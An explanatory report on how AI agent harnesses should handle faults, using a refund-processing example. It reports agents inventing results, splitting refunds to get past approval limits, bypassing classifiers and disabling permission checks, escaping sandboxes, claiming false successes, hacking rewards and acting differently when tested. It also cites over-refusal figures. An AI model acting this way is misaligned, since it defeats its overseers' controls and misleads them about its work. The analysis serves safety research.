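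Much of this improvement comes from code making the decision. The guidance sentence tells the model what to do, so the scores mostly measure how well models follow an instruction rather than how well they diagnose a fault. To choose the sentence, Woo and colleagues had their software infer the kind of error from its wording. In ToolMaze, it chose correctly for 29.8 percent of explicit errors, chose wrongly for 3.9 percent, and gave no guidance for the rest. Even so, the notes raised the pass rate under explicit errors by 14.2 points for small models and 10.5 points for large ones. They made no measurable difference in Kraishan's tasks.

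Another version received the exact kind of each injected fault. It scored a further 16.8 and 18.5 points higher, even though it put its guidance in the tool result, the weaker position. Knowing the kind of fault may therefore matter more than where the guidance appears. A tool's developer often knows the kind of fault, but MCP's isError flag records only whether a call failed.

In a small test, a coding agent could not do its task honestly because a data service refused it access. The agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the note, but in seven runs without it. In the other five, it wrote a file of invented results.

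The text for transient errors tells the model to expect a retry to succeed, so Woo and colleagues recommend it only for calls that are safe to repeat. A note in a user message can also look like an instruction from the user. Their note begins by naming the tool runtime as the source, and other harnesses should label their notes as clearly.

### Which decisions suit code

Code should run exact checks. When Dip and colleagues asked the three GPT-5.6 models to run the count check themselves, wrong answers under faults fell to 4.5 percent, but correct answers on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1 to 20.4 percent, apparently because the models mostly refused to answer. When the harness ran the check and withheld counts that failed it, the models answered 98.1 percent of fault-free tasks correctly.

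The harness can also repeat a call that only reads data. In ToolMaze tasks with a quiet fault that occurred once, sending every call twice and using the second response completed 60.4 percent of tasks, compared with 47.6 percent for SilentGuard. But the harness has to know which calls are safe to repeat, because the same rule repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run when it was applied to every call.

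Letting the harness replace a wrong value is riskier than having it report that the value failed a check. One version of SilentGuard worked out the count another way and returned it as verified. This gave the right number in 57.3 percent of runs with the faults it was designed for. But on the six new kinds of fault, 49 of the counts it marked as verified were wrong, and users could not tell them from correct ones.

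The model is better suited to choosing between substitute tools, since the choice depends on what the task still needs. It is also better suited to weighing a warning from a learned rule, such as one that flags an unusually high refund, which may be a mistake or may come from an expensive order. The harness can support these decisions by listing the available tools and allowing the model to report that it has no answer. It can still limit retries and reject any final number that has failed an exact check.

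Some faults get past both the model and the harness. No check on a single response can detect a wrong count that has the right format and a plausible size. Extra queries to the same service expose many such counts, but not when the service makes the same mistake every time. For example, if a search for "card" also matches "cardboard", the database includes cardboard orders in the count of matches and leaves them out of the count of non-matches, so the two counts still add up to the total. One of the six new faults was of this kind. The count check never raised an alarm for it, and 32 of 36 answers were wrong.

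A check on the response also can't detect that the agent sent the wrong query. If the refund agent wrongly counts the 30 days from the purchase date, it requests the wrong orders, and the database returns them as requested. The response passes the check because the record counts add up and every record meets the filter. To catch the mistake, the harness would have to compare the query with the refund policy.

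## When should an agent stop, degrade or continue?

When a check fails, the harness can stop the run, let it continue, or degrade it to part of its function. This choice doesn't arise for faults that no check detects. Stopping can do more damage than the fault if the system has no safe state to stop in. For the refund run, a rough calculation favors degrading over a wide range of uncertainty about whether the run is faulty. The agent keeps working but holds back the payments. This only works if someone reads the refunds waiting for approval, and experiments suggest that people often don't.

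### Where stopping is safe

Fail-safe design began with railway signals in the late nineteenth century, according to IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems*. If a wire broke or a relay failed, the signal showed "stop", because stopping a train unnecessarily delays it, while wrongly letting it proceed can cause a collision. Engineers call this principle de-energize-to-safe, because the system is safe when unpowered.

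An aircraft in flight has no safe state to stop in, so Hitt and Mulcare (2001) require a fault-tolerant avionics system to keep operating safely despite faults. It has to detect the error, assess the damage, recover and isolate the fault in flight. The answers to five questions explain why the flight control system is fail-operational while the railway signal is fail-safe.

| Question | Railway signal | Flight control computer | Refund run |
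|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a safe state? | Yes, with the trains standing still | Not in the air | Yes, between two refunds |
| Does the system need to locate the fault? | No, any fault leads to "stop" | Yes, to switch off the right computer | Yes, to stop one order instead of all of them |
| Can anyone reverse a wrong action? | Not a collision | Often not in time | Rarely, once the customer has the money |
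| Is there an independent substitute? | Staff can direct trains by hand | A second computer, if it doesn't share the fault | A person in finance |
| How long can the function be absent? | Minutes or hours | A fraction of a second | A day or two |

Based on these answers, the refund run is much more like the signal than the aircraft. But the answers can change during a run. Stopping between two refunds is harmless, but stopping just after a refund request can leave it unclear whether the payment went through.

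Laws on AI mostly leave this question open. Perez notes in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts them "in a safe state", but does not define that state. Perez examined forty governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia. Only seven contained binding requirements for stopping, and none fully covered how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume.

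### How a stop destroyed Ariane 5

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a rule that required a computer to shut down after an error.

The rocket had two inertial reference units with identical hardware and software, which measured its orientation and movement. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a standby. Both ran a function that aligned the unit before launch. This function served no purpose after lift-off, but the engineers had kept it running for the first 40 seconds of flight because Ariane 4 had needed it.

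Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so one value in the alignment function exceeded 32,767, the limit of the 16-bit integer that the software converted it to. Engineers had identified seven variables that could overflow this way and protected four. They left this one unprotected because they believed it would stay well within the limit.

The failed conversion raised an exception. For any exception, the specification required the unit to report a failure, store the details and shut down its processor. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed one 72-millisecond data cycle later, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The main computer processed a diagnostic pattern from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme position, which tore the rocket apart.

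The conversion error alone would not have destroyed the rocket. The Inquiry Board concluded that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal". Restarting was not feasible because a unit can hardly recalculate its orientation in flight. The shutdown rule came from a habit of planning only for random hardware failures, where it makes sense to shut down one unit and use the other. A design error affects both units, so both shut down, although the board describes them as still healthy.

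ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* advises that no sensor should stop sending its best available data and that engineers should, where possible, confine exceptions to the task that raised them. Both remedies are relevant to agents. In the refund run, for example, a crash in the subagent that writes the summary shouldn't stop the refunds.

The advice to keep sending data doesn't suit every fault. Following it would have saved Ariane 5 because the error occurred in a function the rocket no longer needed. But if a gyroscope had broken, the unit's best estimate could have been badly wrong, and switching to the standby would have been right.

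### The case for continuing

Some programs do better when they ignore their errors. *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing* (Rinard, Cadar and colleagues, 2004) describes a compiler for C programs, which can accidentally write past the end of a block of memory and corrupt whatever lies beyond it. Safer compilers add checks that halt the program when this happens. This compiler adds the same checks but lets the program continue, discarding invalid writes and making up values for invalid reads.

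The made-up values ran through the small integers, with 0 and 1 appearing most often. If every value had been the same, a program could have looped forever, for instance while searching for a slash that never appeared.

In tests on five widely used programs with known memory errors, including the Apache web server and the mail reader Mutt, failure-oblivious versions, which continue past such errors, kept serving their users. Mutt's error occurred with certain unusual folder names. The ordinary version crashed, and a version with checks that halt the program on a memory error exited before the user saw a screen. The failure-oblivious version cut the name short and asked the mail server for a folder that didn't exist. The server returned an ordinary error, which Mutt could handle, and the user could read the other folders. Restarting would not have helped, because Mutt would have encountered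 the same folder name every time it started.

Rinard and colleagues attribute these results to short error propagation distances. A server handles one request and then moves on to the next, so an error in one request rarely affects another. They expect the method to work less well where a single error can spread through much of the computation, as in many numerical programs.

An early mistake in a single agent's context can affect the rest of the run, as it can in a numerical program. The agent would have no way to tell a made-up value from a real one.

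After a failure, moving on to the next order is much safer than continuing with the one that failed. If each order has its own context, a failure in order 217 need not affect order 218. AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* recommends continuing past failed items in batch jobs, provided the job returns a list of which items succeeded, which failed and why.

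Rinard and colleagues also warn of a bystander effect, in which developers rely on the recovery mechanism and fix fewer of their own errors. They suggest banning the mechanism during development, and their compiler can log every error it suppresses.

### Fallback and failover

When a component fails, engineers often want to get the same result another way. In *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, Gabrielson of AWS distinguishes failover, which repeats the activity on another copy of the same service, from fallback, which uses a different mechanism. He writes that Amazon almost never uses fallback.

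His main example is an outage of Amazon's shopping site in about 2001. The site had begun to show shipping speeds for every product, sometimes 25 or more on a page. The database that held this information couldn't keep up, so engineers gave each web server a cache, a local store of recent answers. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly.

This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. Every web server then queried the database at once and locked it up. The whole site went down because the servers were all waiting for it. Amazon's warehouses depended on the same database, so they stopped worldwide too. Without the fallback, customers would only have been unable to see the shipping speeds.

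The fallback almost never ran, so nobody had noticed its flaw. Testing would probably have missed the flaw too, since it appeared only when many machines failed together. Gabrielson also questions the logic of sending traffic to the database when the engineers had added the cache because the database couldn't handle that traffic.

His remedy is to use both routes all the time. A service can request the answer from both sources and choose between them at random, so that engineers soon notice if one stops working. He calls this failover rather than fallback. The shop could send every tenth order to a second model, instead of first trying that model during an outage. Ariane 5 had failover, with a standby in constant use, but the standby shared the fault. A good substitute therefore needs to be independent and in regular use.

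Agents add a further risk because, during a run, a model can invent a fallback that no engineer has seen. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

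Degrading means giving up part of the result, whereas fallback means seeking all of it by another route. AWS recommends graceful degradation but generally advises against fallback. It also says that the degraded path should be much simpler than the normal one and that developers need to test it.

### What a degraded agent can still do

A degraded agent can usually still read but not write. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) gives the example of a clinical assistant that can still summarize charts it has permission to see but can no longer alter data. AWS suggests queuing writes while a database is unavailable, so that the system can still accept customers' requests.

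In the refund run, the harness could withdraw the payment tool and let the agent keep looking up orders and checking them against the policy. Each refund the agent proposes would then go into a queue for a person to approve before any money moves.

The harness also has to make degraded mode visible and decide when it ends. The design in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) records the mode so that nobody mistakes it for normal operation. *Physical AI* (2026), which deals with robots, recommends returning to normal only when there is evidence that the cause is gone. If the fault was a wrong total in the database, one successful call to the payment provider would be weak evidence of that.

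### A cost rule for the refund run

The shop can compare the three options if it can roughly estimate what each would cost. Let *q* be the probability that the agent's state is wrong after a check has raised a doubt. Suppose the 400 disputed orders average $50 each, so the run handles $20,000, and assume pessimistically that the shop loses all of it if the state is wrong.

- Continuing costs nothing if the state is right and $20,000 if it is wrong, so the expected cost is 20,000*q* dollars.
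- Stopping costs $200 in staff time and late refunds, whether or not anything was wrong.
- Degrading costs $40 for a person to review the queue. If the state is wrong, the reviewer misses 5 percent of the money, or $1,000. The expected cost is 40 + 1,000*q* dollars.

| Chance that the state is wrong | Continue | Degrade | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | **$20** | $41 | $200 |
| 1% | $200 | **$50** | $200 |
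| 5% | $1,000 | **$90** | $200 |
| 20% | $4,000 | $240 | **$200** |

Continuing and degrading cost the same when 20,000*q* = 40 + 1,000*q*, which gives a *q* of about 0.2 percent. Degrading and stopping cost the same when 40 + 1,000*q* = 200, which gives 16 percent. The harness should therefore continue when *q* is below about 0.2 percent, degrade between 0.2 and 16 percent, and stop above 16 percent.

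Running another check first may cost less than stopping, degrading or continuing right away. If a separate count of the orders costs $10 and reliably reveals whether the state is wrong, the harness can run the count and stop only if it finds an error. At a *q* of 5 percent, this costs $10 + 0.05 × $200 = $20 on average, compared with $90 for degrading.

Ordinary code should apply the rule, because models lean toward continuing. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls this compliance bias and traces it partly to benchmarks that score only completed tasks. An agent that guesses a missing record number may get full marks, while one that stops to ask may get none. The paper cites work showing that graders of web agents gave zero both to an agent that abstained and to one that leaked a user's credit card.

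Prompts can counteract this bias in some models. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) told agents to quit whenever they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. Across 12 models and 144 simulated scenarios, the average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. The instruction hardly affected the Llama models, but Claude 4 Sonnet quit in 72 percent of scenarios and its safety score more than doubled. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous and risky, so the results don't show how often such an agent would quit during routine work.

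### Where the rule breaks down

*q* is the least reliable number in the calculation. Bonagiri and colleagues note that language models' own probability estimates are often poorly calibrated, so the harness can't rely on the model's stated confidence. The agent's expressions of doubt don't help much either. If 2 percent of results are wrong, the detection and false-report rates that Kraishan measured for wrong values imply that *q* is about 4 percent when the agent objects and about 1 percent when it doesn't. Under the rule, the decision is to degrade in both cases, so the agent's objection wouldn't change it. A failed exact check is much stronger evidence and can justify stopping on its own.

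Rare, extreme losses can also dominate the result. Suppose one wrong state in a hundred leads the agent to do $10 million of damage, for instance by deleting the customer database. This adds 100,000*q* dollars to the cost of continuing and lowers the threshold for continuing from about 0.2 to 0.03 percent. But nobody can estimate such a probability well, and a small company might not survive the loss even if the average looked acceptable. The shop should instead deny the agent any credential that could cause such damage, which removes this loss from the calculation.

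The rule also assumes that stopping costs a fixed $200, but the cost can rise when many agents stop at once. In December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before going ahead. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

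Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. How much disruption one stopped car caused depended on how many others stopped at the same time. The finance department would have the same problem if a failure at the payment provider paused all of the shop's agents.

Moving to a supposedly safe state can cause harm. In 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise stopped after a collision, then tried to pull over and, according to Cruise, pulled a person forward. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, records that Cruise recalled the software, which could make a car pull over when it should have stayed put. For robots, *Physical AI* warns against stopping immediately with a heavy load in the air, since the machine may first have to put the load down.

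Stopping an agent partway through a transaction can cause harm, so the harness should stop only at points the developer has chosen in advance, such as after it has logged the outcome of one refund and before it sends the next.

### The four faults again

The table applies these considerations to the four faults from the start of the refund example.

| Fault | Action | Reason | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
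| The query returns 200 of 400 orders | Degrade: settle these 200 and report the run as incomplete | The 200 rows are correct, and the other orders can wait a day | Finance, that 200 orders remain; the developer, about the cap on rows |
| A refund call times out | Stop work on that order and continue with the others | The fault affects one order, and a second payment may be irreversible | Finance, if the outcome is still unknown after 24 hours |
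| The subagent loops | Stop the subagent and let ordinary code print a table of refunds | A simple substitute exists, and no payment depends on the summary | Finance, in a note on the table; the developer, with the log |
| The agent misreads the refund policy | Stop all refund decisions in every batch | The error affects every late parcel, and other subagents probably share it | The person responsible for the policy, with a list of the customers refused |

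The harness can respond to the short query and the misread policy only if one of its checks detects them. Its response to timeouts depends on how many occur. If several refunds in a row time out, the circuit breaker should open and the harness should degrade the whole run.

### Do people read what they approve?

Two of these responses can end with a person deciding, and degrading always does. Frequent requests may teach people to approve without reading. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably for harmless actions, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

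In a controlled test, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

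The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason than most users to be careful. Anthropic was also promoting the classifier as a replacement for the prompts. But the decline within sessions is hard to explain without fatigue or habit. Willison, a software developer, accepts that constant approval requests don't work but notes that the classifier still lets 11 percent of dangerous commands through.

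This evidence casts doubt on the case for degrading, because the cost rule assumed a reviewer who catches 95 percent of the money in wrong refunds. A reviewer who caught only 13.6 percent would miss $17,280 of the $20,000, and degrading would cost 40 + 17,280*q* dollars. Degrading would then never be the cheapest choice, so the shop should continue when *q* is below 1 percent and stop when it is above. With the other costs unchanged, degrading is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches more than a fifth of the loss. Refunds may be easier to judge than shell commands, and the shop could test its reviewer by adding a few deliberately wrong refunds to the queue.

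Other evidence suggests that the number of prompts is only part of the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave 113 people without software backgrounds a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved every action separately. Another first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

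The standing rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but the group that used them blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that had to review every action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They had themselves approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. The groups differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why people with fewer prompts approved more, but it does suggest that reducing prompts is not enough to make people careful.

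The content of an approval prompt probably matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script it runs can contain anything.

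People seem to examine plans more closely than individual permission requests. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39 percent of Claude's plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan simply because it is poor, so the gap overstates the difference in attention. It is still a reason to ask one question about a whole batch rather than 20 questions about single orders. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has similarly argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

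Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a pause that doesn't always involve a person. The harness blocks the next call, identifies what is missing and responds in one of three ways. If a required detail is missing, it asks the user for it. If it can't confirm the current state, it runs one limited check and hands over to a person only if the check fails. If nobody has authorized a high-impact action, it states the consequences and requests approval. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, the method blocked 87.5 to 91 percent of hazardous actions. Usability on authorized tasks was 75 to 92 percent, so the method also obstructed some legitimate work.

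For the refund run, a useful message might read, "The database lists 400 disputes but the query returned 200. Settle these 200 now?" The reviewer can answer this without reading 200 orders. If the reviewer refuses a call, the agent must not pursue the same purpose through other calls. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one participant refused several requests, saw the agent continue by another route, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

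### Agents that repair live systems

The choice is hardest when the agent's job is to deal with faults in other systems. Some engineers want agents to respond first when a live service breaks and to call a person only if they can't fix it. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects this to work in many cases but warns of an incident in which the agents try a repair, make things worse and try again, and people join only after several failed attempts. The people then have to understand the original fault, the effects of the repairs and the agents' behavior, and may have to counteract changes the agents are still making.

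This is a prediction, and Hochstein cites no case of it. His main evidence is that agents can behave in ways nobody expected, as when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez adds that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Zhao and colleagues also provide some support for the warning, since they saw agents keep repairing the wrong thing in failed runs.

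The harness can reduce this risk by alerting a person when the agent begins its first repair, rather than after its last. It can also limit the number of repair attempts and restrict the agent to read access once it reaches the limit. The agent then can't make further changes but can still help people find out what happened.

People also need a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on its cooperation. Perez argues that this requires controls the agent can't alter or get around, such as revoking its credentials. Instructions are a poor substitute, partly because an agent may obey the wrong person. In one case Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and told an agent to shut down. The agent did so, deleted its files and gave him its administrator rights.

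## When does silent recovery become an alignment problem?

Silent recovery is when an agent gets past a fault and finishes its task without leaving any sign that something went wrong. It is often harmless, and nobody wants a message about every database query that needed a second attempt. An alignment problem is a gap between what an AI system does and what the people responsible for it want. Silent recovery becomes one when the agent recovers in a way those people would have objected to and they don't find out. Whether this happens depends mainly on what the agent changed to get past the fault.

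### Three kinds of silent recovery

The simplest kind of silent recovery masks a transient fault. An order lookup times out, the harness repeats it, and the second attempt returns the order. The request, permissions and result are the same as they would have been without the timeout, so the shop loses nothing if the retry goes unreported. The exception is when retries become more frequent over time. If they rise from one call in a hundred to one in five, something is failing, and a count of retries is enough to show it.

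An agent can also substitute a different result or method without saying so. Suppose the carrier's tracking service is down and the agent can't look up when an order arrived. It estimates the delivery date by adding three days to the dispatch date, then reports that the customer complained after the 30-day limit. The shop assumes the delivery date came from the carrier's records. If the report had included the words "delivery date estimated", the same decision would have been graceful degradation, because the shop would have known that it relied on an estimate.

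Silent recovery is most serious when an agent treats a restriction as a fault. Suppose the payment tool rejects any refund above $100 unless a manager approves it. The agent owes a customer $180, so it sends two refunds of $90. The tool worked correctly, and the agent's recovery defeated a safeguard. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did something similar when it hit a credential mismatch and looked for a token that would work.

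Only the retried timeout is ordinary fault tolerance, which keeps a system delivering what its owners specified. When the agent substitutes something else, it changes what the system delivers. When it works around a limit, it changes what it is allowed to do, and that decision belongs to whoever set the limit.

An agent often can't tell a restriction from a fault, as the locked files in the tests by Kaynar and colleagues illustrate. Mistaking a fault for a restriction delays the task, but the opposite mistake is more serious because the agent removes a protection without its owner's knowledge.

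A correct outcome can also hide a breach of the rules. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes work by Cao and colleagues on customer-service runs that a benchmark had scored as successes. They found violations in 27 to 78 percent of these runs, such as skipping a required policy check or inventing a communication, though they relied partly on language models to judge the violations.

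### Missing evidence

One argument for treating silent recovery as an alignment problem is that it removes the evidence of an agent's misbehavior. If the agent splits the $180 refund and reports only "refund issued", the shop sees a clean record. The shop may give the agent more authority because of that record and not discover the habit until it does real damage.

How serious this is depends on how much people can learn from an agent's reports. Advani compared agents' closing messages with the actual state of the systems they worked on. The main data are 9,876 runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Of these, 1,730 failed. Advani calls a failed run a false success if the agent claimed to have completed an action that had not happened, such as a refund that wasn't in the database.

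| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 of 1,797 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 of 4,029 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 of 4,050 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In the airline and retail domains, about one run in ten ended in a false success. False successes made up between 13 percent (GPT-5.2) and 79 percent (Qwen3-Max-Thinking) of each model's failures. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's written reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked, rather than checks on whether it had. The labels came from a search for typical phrases, and human reviewers agreed with them on 91.5 percent of a sample of 200 runs.

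The telecom rate may be low because the simulated customer in that domain can check the state of the system. This would suggest that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can verify them. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because the domain had only 15 false successes and also differs from the others in other ways.

Advani found the same problem in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps. Agents write "success" or "fail" to a database at the end of a task, and they wrote "success" in 75.8 percent of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry. This result doesn't depend on interpreting the agents' wording. But the models were older ones such as GPT-4o, and the figure covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two wrote "success" whenever they finished.

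Many of these agents probably hadn't detected their failures, so false success is not always silent recovery. Someone who reads only the closing message can't tell the two apart.

A second model that reads the whole run does not reliably detect false successes. Advani measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real success. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Across five judge models and five prompts, the best score was 0.64, and giving the judges the full task specification did not improve it. The judges tended to treat confident language as evidence that the work was done. A classifier based on words and word pairs scored about 0.83 on tasks excluded from its training data.

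Advani also reports that when each method flags 10 percent of runs for human review, the classifier catches 72 percent of false successes and the best judge catches 13 percent. This comparison exaggerates the difference. The published rates imply that false successes made up about 7 percent of the runs in the classifier's test but about 45 percent in the judge's, where flagging 10 percent of runs can catch at most about 22 percent of the false successes. The classifier still has the better AUROC, which doesn't depend on this mix, though half of the runs it flags are false alarms.

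Both methods are also easy to mislead. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, the verdict changed in roughly 20 to 25 percent of cases. A monitor that relies on an agent's wording would therefore become less useful if training taught agents to write more convincing reports.

Sometimes the evidence exists but doesn't reach anyone. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) catalogs 22 incidents in a production agent system. They included at least 28 cases where the system contained an error signal but nobody received it in a form they could act on. New cases kept appearing at a roughly constant rate as the developers added defenses. A complete log is therefore not enough unless the system also alerts the right person.

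Monitoring can detect when agents work around faulty safeguards. During internal use of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model occasionally bypassed safety classifiers or permission hooks that had stopped working properly, in some cases by claiming more authority than the user had given it. In very rare cases, it started subagents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. The share of affected runs could be higher, because a run contains many completions. If cases were independent and occurred in 0.01 percent of completions, a run with 200 completions would have about a 2 percent chance of containing one.

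An agent should log every retry so that a program can count them, but it should not notify people of each one, because the recoveries that matter would be hard to find. Suppose the refund run makes 2,000 model requests and one in twenty needs a retry. The shop would get 100 notices about retries, with the split refund somewhere among them. People who saw many approval prompts in Anthropic's test became less likely to refuse a dangerous one, and a long list of harmless notices would probably have a similar effect.

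### Rewards for finished tasks

Another argument concerns reinforcement learning, one of the methods developers use to train agents. A model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the developers intended, for example by editing a test so that faulty code passes.

This kind of training can reward an agent for concealing a workaround. Suppose a task needs data that the agent has no permission to read. Stopping and reporting the problem scores 0. A workaround scores 1 if the grader doesn't detect it and −1 if it does, so disclosing the workaround always scores −1. If the grader detects only 10 percent of concealed workarounds, concealing one scores 0.8 on average (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1)). Training then favors concealing the workaround over either disclosing it or stopping.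 Stopping scores higher on average than concealment only if the grader detects more than half of concealed workarounds.

Research on how far such habits spread has produced mixed results. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports on a November 2025 Anthropic study. The researchers told a pretrained model about ways to cheat for a higher score, and then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks. Models that learned to cheat could also deceive people and sabotage work. Strict instructions against cheating made this more likely, perhaps because a model rewarded for cheating despite a ban also learns to disregard instructions.

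*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a much weaker effect. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial examples of code that changed, skipped or hard-coded the answers to tests. It scored 0 percent on their main test of misalignment, as did a version of o3-mini that hacked its rewards. However, they found some subtler misaligned behavior when they tested the models for deception. The studies used different models, training methods and tests, any of which could explain the disagreement.

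Rewarding agents for finished tasks will probably encourage them to hide workarounds, because the incentive is direct. Whether this habit turns into wider misalignment seems to depend on how the agents are trained, and the evidence so far doesn't show how often that happens.

### Incompetence or intent

A concealed workaround doesn't prove that an agent means to deceive. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies reward hacking in models that can edit both their code and its tests, attributes this behavior to incentives and a badly specified goal. It distinguishes reward hacking from scheming, which requires an aim to deceive. Anthropic likewise judged that Mythos 5.1's workarounds served the user's task and not an independent goal. An agent may also leave a workaround out of its report because it lost track of what it did, or because nobody asked for such details.

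The agent's motive makes no difference to the shop's customers, and if the agent sends two $90 refunds without approval, the shop has lost control of its limit either way. But the motive matters for choosing a remedy. More checks will reveal more of an agent's honest mistakes, because it makes them whether or not a check could catch them. If the agent has instead learned to avoid detection, it will misbehave mainly where no check applies, so it can pass every new check and still cause harm elsewhere.

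Test results alone can't settle the question for newer models. In Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). This is a large improvement, but the model may behave better when it believes it is being tested than it does in ordinary use. In Anthropic's separate behavioral audit, Mythos 5.2's belief that it was being tested influenced at least one substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how this belief changed what the model did.

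### Retrying until a check passes

Hidden errors can also build up without any bad incentive or intent. A harness that retries until a result passes a check accepts any error the check misses. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability *p* = 60 percent, wrong in a way the check catches with probability *v* = 30 percent, and wrong in a way it misses with probability *h* = 10 percent. If the attempts are independent and the harness retries only after a caught error, the chance of accepting a correct result within *k* attempts is *p*(1 − *v*ᵏ)/(1 − *v*), and the chance of accepting an error is *h*(1 − *v*ᵏ)/(1 − *v*).

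| Attempts allowed | Correct | Hidden error | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 78% | 13% | 9% |
| 3 | 83% | 14% | 3% |
| Unlimited | 86% | 14% | 0% |

Retries help a good deal here, and most of the gain comes from the first two. They also raise hidden errors from 10 to 14 percent. The share of accepted results that are wrong stays at one in seven no matter how many attempts the harness allows. If all tasks were like this one, a result from a late attempt would be as trustworthy as one from the first.

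Some real tasks are impossible for an agent. If each attempt at such a task has a 10 percent chance of producing a wrong answer that passes the harness's checks, a harness that allows up to ten attempts will accept a wrong answer with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Without retries, it would have reported a failure 90 percent of the time.

Suppose the shop has 100 orders, of which 90 are like the first example and 10 are impossible to settle, perhaps because the delivery record no longer exists. The agent soon settles most of the ordinary orders, so the impossible ones make up a growing share of those it is still retrying.

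| Attempt on which the result passed | Share of these results that are wrong |
|---|---|
| First | 16% |
| Second | 18% |
| Third | 25% |
| Fourth | 40% |
| Fifth | 63% |

Raising the limit from three attempts to ten would add about two correct results and four hidden errors. A user who sees only the final answer can't tell whether it passed on the first attempt or the fifth, although an answer that passed on the fifth is much more likely to be wrong.

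The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but often they aren't. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found that when a coding agent repeatedly fails a task without noticing, its wrong patches are nearly identical, because it misreads the problem the same way each time. If the check can catch that wrong answer, further retries do little harm, and the 65 percent figure is too high. Switching models helps with some of these tasks. Only one of the four models went wrong this way on sixteen of them, but at least three did on seven others.

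Changing the prompt or model between attempts is a sensible response to repeated mistakes, but it also makes the attempts more independent, which gives wrong answers more chances to pass the check. The same happens when an agent keeps trying different queries until one passes, as it did when Dip and colleagues left rejected counts in the context.

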